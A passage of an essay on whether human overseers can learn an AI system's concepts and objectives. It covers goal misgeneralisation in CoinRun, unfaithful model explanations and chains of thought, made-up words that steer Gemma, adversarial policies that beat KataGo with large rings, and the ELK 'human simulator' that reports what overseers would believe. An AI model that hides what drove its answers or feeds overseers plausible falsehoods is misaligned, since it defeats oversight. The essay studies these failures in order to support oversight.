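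But changed circumstances can also provide the missing evidence. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) considered an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. If such an agent takes action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a*|*s*), its reward must have the form

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′),

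where λ is the weight on randomness, *T* gives the probability of each next state *s*′, and the sum runs over these states. The function *v* gives the value of being in each state, and the observer can choose it freely. With ten states and four actions, for example, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves ten unknowns, one for each state.

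Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to an added constant. For example, an agent in the chain that finishes under both discount factors can't have the shaped reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee successful transfer even when they don't fully identify the reward.

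These positive results are encouraging for the study of AI, because experimenters can copy a system and place the copies in many environments, which they can't do with a person. But the proof by Cao and colleagues assumes that the observer knows the policies, the transition probabilities, the discount factors and λ. It also assumes that the agent plans optimally, given its bonus for randomness, and that its reward stays the same throughout. Most of these assumptions are at best approximations for a large neural network.

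### Telling preferences from irrationality

The assumption about planning is the hardest to do without. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without it. They divide an agent into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward into a policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. For every reward, some planner makes the pair compatible. AlphaZero's moves are compatible with a reward for winning and a planner that chooses moves well, but also with a reward for losing and a planner that reliably chooses the worst moves for that purpose. Both pairs predict the same moves in every position, so observing more games can't show which is correct.

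Armstrong and Mindermann find that favoring simpler descriptions does not help rule out the second one. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. Given any such pair, one can put a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program. Other absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. In one, the agent has no preferences and the planner outputs π regardless. In another, the agent considers only the immediate reward, which is 1 for the action π specifies and 0 for any other.

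The proofs assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more data would not solve the problem. They also assume a programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Even without this conjecture, simplicity fails to separate a reward from its opposite.

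We can rule out that AlphaZero's objective is to lose because its engineers wrote the search procedure and know that it favours moves with higher estimated value. That knowledge doesn't come from its moves, and no one has that kind of knowledge about a system whose planning developed during training. Armstrong and Mindermann think people understand one another because they share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A grandmaster who infers an objective from a program's moves relies on similar assumptions. They are probably sound for chess, where good play is easy to recognise, but much less secure for a machine with unfamiliar aims.

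### When a system learns a different goal

Knowing an agent's training objective doesn't remove the need to infer its internal objective from behaviour, because the two may differ. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, describes one way this could happen. The paper calls the learning algorithm the base optimiser because it searches for network parameters that score well. If the resulting network also searches for ways to achieve some goal, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser, and its goal may differ from the training objective. Many networks aren't optimisers in this sense. An image classifier, for example, is produced by optimisation but doesn't itself search for a way to reach a goal.

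In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that learned the wrong goals in simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the trained agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but the intended goal does not.

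Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their standard agent reached the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right reached it in 55.50%. A coin often lies somewhere on the way, so the agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. The researchers also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and one co-author work for the company Aligned AI, and the paper presents a proprietary remedy for the problem. Its scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, but the comparison with the crude program is still informative.

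An observer who had watched only the training levels could have predicted the agent's moves very well while believing that it wanted the coin, because nothing in those levels distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Moving the coin distinguishes the two goals, and a few levels like this in training can greatly change what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

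In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. A person who had learned from the training levels that the agent goes for keys would have been right. But she would naturally have called keys a means, as Schut and colleagues call AlphaZero's concepts instrumental, and might not have suspected that the agent would keep pursuing them after they stopped being useful.

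These agents are small and several years old, and newer evidence on language models is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralisation to emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a language model behave badly on many others. This generalisation is certainly unintended, but it is less clear that such a model pursues a particular wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent seems to. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training agents on the situations in which they fall furthest short of the best possible result helps prevent goal misgeneralisation, because these situations tend to separate the intended goal from its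 substitutes.

Researchers have also begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over possible objectives instead of a single answer, and narrows it as evidence comes in. The researchers tested this on a model trained to avoid toxic language, and found that training a model with the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward. *Learning from Failures* (2025) narrows the set of possible rewards by focusing on pairs of answers that a reward model ranks wrongly or with little confidence. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a model's reward and examines the reconstruction's internal features to find those that encourage the model to exploit flaws in its training reward.

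These methods reduce the ambiguity and make it easier to see. But a reward inferred from one model need not be what that model pursues, even if it trains a second model to behave well, and only models with planted objectives have an independent record to check it against. *The Alignment Auditor* also flags prompts for which its inferred objective is unreliable because they are unlike the evidence it was inferred from. This warning is useful, but these may be the prompts on which an overseer most needs an answer.

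### Is there anything more to an objective than a pattern?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that an objective is something hidden that choices may or may not reveal. We often predict a system by treating it as a rational agent and asking what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. One of his standard examples was a chess computer. To guess its next move, it usually helps to assume that it wants to win and ask what the best move is. According to Dennett, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably across a wide range of situations, then the system really has those beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about what it wants. Philosophers with views of this kind, called interpretationists, can say that someone who predicts an agent broadly and well by attributing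 an objective to it has understood the objective.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in a somewhat similar way. They compare the explanation that a system is an agent pursuing some reward with the explanation that it is a device following some fixed policy. The system counts as goal-directed if its behaviour is, on average, more probable under the first explanation. They can then calculate which rewards best fit its behaviour. The definition does not require the network to contain a representation of the goal.

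Interpretationism also has a good answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, who show that behaviour and simplicity can't rule out an agent that wants to lose but always does what is worst for losing. An interpretationist replies that the assumption they could not derive from behaviour, that the agent is roughly rational, is part of what it means to attribute desires to it. Their description is then just a perverse way of describing an agent that wants to win. We interpret other people in much this way, and nobody thinks we must examine their brains before we can know what they want.

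Interpretationism gives the simpler verdict on the chain. As long as the discount factor stays at 0.9, the original and shaped rewards predict the same choices, so it seems pointless to ask which one the agent really has, just as it would be to ask whether a room is really at 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. If the agent also says that it hates finishing, a good interpretation has to account for that statement too, since it is part of the agent's behaviour. The agent may be reporting the reward for the next step instead of what it prefers overall. But if lowering the discount factor would make the agent stop at *s*₁, the two rewards no longer describe the same pattern, because a sensible interpretationist includes what the agent would do in such cases, whether or not anyone observes them.

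The same reading applies to CoinRun. "Get the coin" and "go right" would be equally correct if the pattern covered only the training levels, but "go right" is clearly better once the pattern includes levels where the coin is elsewhere. It was better even before anyone moved the coin, because the agent was already disposed to run past it. So even on the interpretationist's view, an observer who had predicted every move in training could still have been wrong about the objective. Langosco and colleagues also considered that the agent might be heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. That hypothesis also predicted the agent's behaviour well until they ran further experiments, which supported "go right".

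I think this means the philosophical disagreement matters less for oversight than it first appears. Interpretationists and their opponents differ about whether any question remains once we know what a system would do in every possible situation, and no overseer will ever know that much. The grandmasters' final test used new puzzles of the kind they had already studied, so passing it doesn't show the broad predictive success that interpretationism requires. Opponents also have a practical reason to care how systems work inside, because two systems that have behaved identically so far may work differently, and knowing how they work may help predict where they will diverge.

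### Systems with no single objective

Claim 3 also assumes that there is one objective to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rational agent need not maximise a single utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. For example, an agent may have no settled preference between two very different things, such as a quiet room and a fast train, and be willing to choose either. It may prefer a quiet room with a view to one without, yet still be willing to choose either the room with a view or the train. No utility function fits these choices. If the quiet room and the train had equal value, the room with a view would have a higher value than the train, so the agent would not be willing to choose the train over it. If they had unequal value, the agent would not have been willing to choose either one at the start.

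Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately build AI systems whose preferences are coherent within a particular task but don't form a single utility function. Training may also produce divided systems by accident. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. Langosco and colleagues found that, in place of the coin, the actor had learned to go in a direction while the critic had learned to value a location. Asking which of these was the agent's objective may be a mistake. The actor's substitute is the better guide to what the agent does, but the critic's could matter if training continued, because the critic's estimates help to shape the actor.

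An accurate description of a system like this might list what it tends to pursue in different circumstances, with gaps where it pursues nothing in particular. Experts could learn parts of that list from examples, and each part might predict the system's choices well in the circumstances it covers. But they would be wrong to treat one part as the whole system's objective and rely on it in other circumstances.

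## Rationalised substitute: learning a different concept that passes the same test

Claim 2 was that the concept the experts learned is the one the system uses. Even if the grandmasters learned something more specific than a distrust of natural moves, it could be a rationalised substitute for the system's concept that makes sense to them and lets them pass the test.

The clerk in the pear example, who based his predictions on the shaded side of the orchard without knowing why, was close to having a rationalised substitute. If he decides that shaded pears ripen slowly and that the machine must be detecting this, he will have a concept, a reason to believe in it and a good record of predictions, but he will be wrong about the machine, which measures density.

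A substitute differs from an approximation. A porter who lifts each pear and judges its size by eye is estimating density, but badly. Most of his mistakes concern pears near the machine's cut-off, and a pair of scales would reduce them. Better information about shade wouldn't help the clerk in the same way, because shade isn't density. The clerk's success isn't luck either, because his predictions will stay accurate on repeated tests as long as the pears come from the same orchard. Nor did anyone who knew the truth set out to deceive him. He arrived at his theory by himself from honest examples.

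### How many concepts fit four puzzles

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke described a function called quus, which gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose a pupil has only added numbers below 57 and has got every answer right. She may have learned addition or quus. Asking her for 68 + 57 would help, since addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, but a teacher could set her smaller sums for years without finding out which she had learned. Kripke went further and questioned whether any fact about the pupil settles which function she means.

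Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, give a less contrived example. A set of photographs labelled "kitchen" may also fit "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff", and a learner can't tell which the label means unless the photographs vary in the right ways. They also imagine a machine that has seen some digits of π and predicts the next ones. However many it gets right, it could still go wrong later. In their terms, a learner understands a concept once it has settled permanently on a correct encoding of it, which can happen after finitely many examples. But an outsider can't know that this has happened, so they conclude that testing has to continue. The grandmasters may therefore have learned the right concepts without anyone being able to tell.

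In practice, nobody learns quus. People prefer simple and familiar hypotheses, and a human teacher has roughly the same preferences as her pupils, so the pupils usually learn the function she had in mind. There is less reason to expect this with AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. If one of its concepts would seem strange to a chess player, her preference for familiar ideas will lead her away from it.

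Many ordinary chess ideas could also fit all four puzzles in a lesson by chance. Suppose a grandmaster can think of 100 features of a plan, such as a retreating bishop or a pawn move near the enemy king, and that each appears in half of all puzzles, independently of the others. A given feature has a 1/16 chance of appearing in all four puzzles, so about six of the 100 should do so by chance. With eight puzzles, the expected number falls to 0.4. Real features overlap and some are much rarer than this, but the example shows that four puzzles may not be enough to single out one concept.

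The scoring was also lenient, because it counted only the move. A strong player may be seriously considering only three or four moves, so two quite different ideas will often lead the player to the same one. The grandmaster who went from zero to two out of four on one concept could have done so with a substitute that worked in only half the puzzles.

Schut and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They write that many concepts may explain why AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another, and that a plan may involve several concepts although their method looks for only one. AlphaZero may therefore have chosen a move largely because of a concept other than the one the method found, and a player who studied the move could have learned that other concept instead.

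Another problem is that the experimenters chose every puzzle because it displayed a concept. Achille and Soatto show that a learner who sees only positive examples can settle on too broad a concept and never correct it. Suppose the concept is "multiple of 6" and the learner sees examples such as 6, 12 and 18. "Multiple of 2" fits all of these numbers, and no further multiple of 6 will contradict it. A learner who tries concepts in a fixed order and keeps the first one that fits will keep "multiple of 2" forever if it comes before "multiple of 6". The grandmasters had somewhat more information, because they could also infer from AlphaZero's choice of one move that it had rejected the others. But the lesson included no positions chosen to show where an idea stops working.

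### Reasons the learner supplies

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour often work out a plausible cause instead of observing the real one. In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. In other experiments, people who had not taken part guessed what would influence someone in the participants' situation, and their guesses resembled the participants' own reports.

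A grandmaster thinks much harder about a chess move than a shopper does about stockings, and her account of her own reasoning is probably more reliable. But when she explains one of AlphaZero's moves, she has no access to the reasoning behind it and can only offer a plausible cause. The player who commented on the quiet queen move to d2 wrote that it stops a knight from coming to e4, protects f4 and places the queen better in case White later pushes a pawn to b4. These are good reasons for the move, but a strong player would look for them in any position, and we can't tell from the note whether the concept vector tracks any of them.

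Schut and colleagues had the same difficulty describing the concepts. They say that a concept is hard to label without oversimplifying it, and that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts because words carry existing ideas. Their label for the concept behind the queen's withdrawal to c1, roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", is as broad as the one about tactical motifs.

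They also graphed another concept's links to familiar concepts that people had labelled. The link from the new concept to White's control of space was positive, but a link in the other direction was negative. They explain that the plan gains space, and that this is easier when White starts with little. The explanation is sensible, but they fitted it to the links after seeing them, and they offer the graph only as a starting point.

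*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes this tendency as confirmation bias. Researchers want to find human-like ideas in a network, so they are quick to accept a familiar name for whatever they find. For example, researchers at OpenAI discovered a single unit whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The paper recommends using a new word for such a concept, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. Even so, the same paper calls AlphaZero's chess concepts "alien, but learnable", as if the test had shown that the players learned those very concepts.

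### Explanations the machine supplies

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that learning from superhuman models is more accessible than ever because models can now explain their actions in English. Asking a model for an explanation helps with claim 2 only if the explanation describes what the model did.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it performed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

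This explanation is a good rationalised substitute because a pupil who followed it would get every sum right but still be wrong about how the model adds. The model need not have been lying. It presumably learned to explain addition from human texts and learned to add separately, in a way it can't report. More worryingly, training could also produce a system that reports whatever a human judge would believe.

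Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues planted no hints, but asked models whether one thing was greater than another and then asked the reverse. The models sometimes answered "yes" to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These models are well over a year old, and the rates vary too much between models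 and tests for us to estimate how often a newer system's explanation will be wrong.

### Words that mean something else to a model

A model can also use an ordinary word in a sense that no dictionary gives. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added made-up words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They adjusted only each new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. For one word, each training example contained an ordinary question, a request for the kind of answer the word named, and a one-sentence reply. After training, the word made Gemma give one-sentence answers.

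They then asked Gemma for ten synonyms, and the list included "lack". To test it, they replaced the new word with "lack" and told the model to "Give me a lack answer". Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call a word like this a machine-only synonym, because it reliably causes the behaviour in machines but seems odd or unrelated to people.

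When the researchers asked Gemini-2.5-Pro for a "lack" answer about how to make tiramisu, it covered the whole recipe in four short sentences that a cook could have used. An English speaker who learned that the new word meant "lack" would probably expect an answer with something missing, which isn't a bad guess, since short answers leave things out.

The researchers tested synonyms for other made-up words in the same way. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering, and asking for a "tiny" one made its answers more often wrong. These effects were modest. On a ten-point scale, "unrivaled" raised flattery from 1.6 to about 3.3, whereas the training examples scored 8.5. The embeddings for the flattery word and the wrong-answer word both started as the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for them included "unique", "tiny" and "little". Some of the synonyms may therefore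 be left over from the starting point and be weak evidence of what the new words had come to mean, but the measured effects on Gemma's answers are real either way.

Longer descriptions did much better. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma a dozen questions about each new word and had another model condense its replies into an instruction. Across seven concepts, these instructions produced an average of 83% of the change seen in the training examples, compared with 92% for the trained words. This is encouraging evidence that a model can sometimes describe what it has learned.

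But an instruction can score well without describing the same concept. For the word that made Gemma give incorrect answers, the written instruction scored 127%, meaning it produced worse answers than the examples it was supposed to describe. Part of the instruction was to reply with a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters, which is quite different from answering a question incorrectly on purpose. The evaluation checks whether a description has the right effect, and the chess study checked whether a player found the right move, so a substitute concept can pass either test.

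### What KataGo was counting

KataGo, a Go program trained much like AlphaZero, has been public since 2019, and many professionals have played against it and used it to analyse positions. These players could choose their own examples, which Achille and Soatto consider a great advantage because a learner can then look for observations that would prove her wrong.

Professional play also changed. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026, treating the board as a network of groups of stones and contested areas. By its measure of strategic tension, professionals who have learned from AI consistently score higher than those who played before it, and the superhuman programs score the same as today's professionals or only slightly higher.

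Even so, none of these players seems to have exploited a basic flaw in how KataGo evaluated groups of stones until Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to find it. In Go, a connected group is captured when it has no empty points next to it. The attacking program led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often did not predict a loss until one move before the capture.

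The attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of another 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it.

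KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network may estimate the strength of a group by starting somewhere on it, following the stones in every direction and adding up the liberties until it reaches the ends. A large ring has no ends, so the network would keep going round and count the same liberties again each time. Wu thinks large rings that are not already safe for other reasons probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, he said this account was more likely than not to be roughly right.

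Wang and colleagues found some evidence that KataGo processes closed rings in a special way. They compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few groups of units in layer 26 responded very differently. This suggests where to look for the mechanism, though it doesn't confirm the counting explanation.

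If Wu is right, KataGo's count of liberties is a real example of a concept like quus. It matches the ordinary concept in more than 99.9% of games and is badly wrong in the rest. *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* argues that KataGo's brittleness is evidence against the view that every learner must converge on certain natural concepts, since few ideas in Go are clearer than a liberty. A professional who studied KataGo's verdicts would have assumed that it counted liberties as she did, and almost every game would have supported that assumption. We don't know whether professionals believed this, because nobody asked them to predict how KataGo would judge a large ring. But any who did believe it had a rationalised substitute that years of successful learning had not exposed.

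Once the right examples were available, people learned quickly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied records of the attacker's games and copied its strategy without help from a computer. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He also made the capture in the remaining game, but the program had enough points to win anyway. This is good evidence that people can learn from examples how a machine evaluates a position, if some of the examples show its evaluation failing.

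KataGo itself was harder to correct. From December 2022, a small share of its training games began from positions with these rings, and the original attacker almost never won after that. But after the attacker trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the defended version.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The final version of KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The new attack used a longer ring and different stones around it, differences that people find subtle and easy to handle. The researchers also built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, and found the same weakness.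 Each set of extra examples seems to have removed one faulty concept and left room for a very similar one.

### What a pass is worth

Some invented numbers show how much separating cases can help. Suppose that, before a test, it is equally likely that a grandmaster has learned AlphaZero's concept or one particular substitute. If she has the true concept, she passes an ordinary test 90% of the time, since even experts slip. If she has the substitute, she passes 70% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a player who passes has the true concept is

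(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

She passed, and we have hardly learned anything. Now suppose that the test consists of separating cases, on which a player with the substitute passes only 10% of the time. A pass then gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A pass on the ordinary test multiplies the odds in favour of the true concept by about 1.3, while a pass on the separating test multiplies them by 9. It would take nine ordinary passes to match one separating pass, even if the results were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a substitute that works on one batch of ordinary puzzles will tend to work on the next.

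This calculation assumes that the experimenters have thought of the right substitute. Suppose instead that the true concept has a probability of 0.5, the substitute they thought of has 0.4, and another that they overlooked has 0.1. If the overlooked one agrees with AlphaZero on these separating cases, a player who has it also passes 90% of the time, and a pass gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.78.

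More tests of the same kind could never raise this above 0.83, because they can't distinguish the true concept from the overlooked substitute. KataGo's defenders faced a similar problem when their new positions stopped the known attack but not the next one.

For a chess concept, experimenters can at least search for cases that distinguish the concept from a substitute, because the concept vector gives a score to any line of play. They could look for positions in which White's bishop can provoke the pawn to h6 but the vector scores that line low, perhaps because Black's king is on the other side of the board. A player who has learned only to provoke the pawn would wrongly choose that line. Researchers have no such score for an AI's internal objectives, except in audits where the objectives were planted.

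### When a substitute is good enough

The philosopher Catherine Elgin would say that this requirement is too strict. In *True Enough* (2017), she argues that scientists often understand the world through what she calls felicitous falsehoods. The ideal gas model, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like this, but a physicist who uses the model understands why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside. Tracking the shape of every molecule would not improve her understanding. Elgin considers such falsehoods part of scientific understanding, not merely a stage on the way to it. A grandmaster's simplified version of AlphaZero's concept could be felicitous in the same way.

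This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding requires an exact copy of the machine's concept. But the physicist also knows that her model is false and roughly where it stops working. She uses a different one at high pressure or when the gas is close to turning into a liquid. The clerk doesn't know that his theory depends on the orchard, and a professional who adopted KataGo's count of liberties would not have known to make an exception for large rings. Their concepts may have been as accurate in everyday use as the ideal gas model, but they didn't know the limits of those concepts, and an ordinary learnability test doesn't check for that knowledge.

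For many purposes, a substitute concept is good enough. If a Go professional has a mistaken belief about positions that hardly ever occur, it will hardly affect her results. A chess player who wins more games because of something she learned from AlphaZero has no reason to care whether it matches the concept AlphaZero uses. An overseer can also work with a substitute if the system stays in familiar situations and she can see and reverse its mistakes.

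An overseer can't rely on a substitute concept when something is searching for its exceptions. Large rings are rare in ordinary Go, but the attacking program produced them in game after game because that was how it won. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", and an overseer's understanding of a system can have the same weakness. A system that pursues an unwanted objective may bring about situations in which her concept fails, even if it doesn't intend to mislead her, because it can get more of what it pursues in them. If the first such failure could be irreversible, she needs to know the limits of her concept beforehand.

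## Ontology mismatch: when human and machine divide the world differently

The merchant's staff could measure a pear's density, and anyone who plays Go can count the liberties that KataGo probably miscounts. In both cases people could say in their own terms what the machine was responding to, but that may not always be possible. An ontology is the set of things and properties a mind or model uses to represent the world, and a machine's ontology may have no clean translation into the human one. Given such an ontology mismatch, an expert could learn exactly the concept the system uses, as claim 2 requires, and still be unable to connect it with anything she cares about.

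### Three forms of mismatch

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe three forms that a mismatch could take. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, which works on making powerful AI systems safe.

The machine may use finer units than people do. For example, it might track only atoms where people see solid objects. Translating would then be laborious, but a correct translation is easy to describe. It would find the atoms that make up an object and check where they are.

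The machine may instead use higher-level abstractions that people lack. An actuary can predict how many houses in a city will burn down next year without thinking about any particular house. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that similarly forecasts the course of a society, using principles that don't involve any individual's wants or beliefs.

The machine's scheme may instead be "messy", neither finer nor higher than a person's, and perhaps not made of anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. It might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about particular things, or consist of many correlations with no hierarchy. Christiano and colleagues worry about this form of mismatch by far the most. They think a mismatch at the level of physics is unlikely and would be relatively easy to translate. Their evidence for messiness is modest. People who looked inside the large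 language models of the time recognised only some of the computation, and the rest might have been familiar concepts that nobody had yet identified.

### The diamond in the vault

The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people will approve of. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge by the footage. But a sequence that leaves a perfect fake in the diamond's place looks just as good on camera as one that stops a thief.

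The predictor must represent the swap somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". The obvious approach is to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" using the predictor's internal computation. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, and the engineers hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in harder ones.

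To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which depend on which. The predictor might have a node for every position in space, recording what occupies it. The human has a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". They want the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds the diamond among the predictor's positions and sets the human node to match. They worry that it will instead be a human simulator, which uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

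Let *z* be the predictor's internal state and *v* the footage and actions. The direct translator computes some function τ(*z*), and the human simulator computes *b*(*v*), what a person would believe on seeing *v*. People label only the cases in which they can tell what happened, and in all of those

τ(*z*) = *b*(*v*).

The two reporters therefore get the same score in training. If people occasionally make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

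| Case | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves an undetectable fake | None, or a mistaken yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters would answer differently about the fake, but it doesn't help in training because nobody watching can label it correctly. Favouring the simpler reporter doesn't reliably help either. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whose size is fixed, while the direct translator may have to grow with the predictor. If it does, the simulator will be the simpler of the two once the predictor is large enough. People could also compare the reporter's answers across similar cases and become suspicious if it reported tampering only when the tampering was visible. Christiano and colleagues think such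 checks narrow the problem, but a bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent.

### A better model with no diamond in it

Another approach is to get labels from people who know more. Someone who had planned the theft could label it correctly, and people with AI assistants could learn enough science to recognise subtler tricks. But the system might still exploit a physical effect that none of them had learned about, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that using ordinary science to teach people everything the predictor knows could take far more computation than training the predictor did.

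"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore discusses a more radical proposal, letting people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. A method called imitative generalisation would search through the changes people could make to their own Bayes net, estimate how well they would predict after each one, and choose the best. If this worked perfectly, people could predict the footage as well as any model that used the same amount of computation, so the gap in knowledge would close.

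Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is ontology mismatch. They would like the new model to add details such as the behaviour of transistors while leaving "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the model that predicts best contains neither. A person using it could say what the camera will show but could not label whether the diamond is in the room. The new model might also keep the old nodes but change what they mean, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. An English speaker who asked Gemma for a "lack" answer would have been in a similar position.

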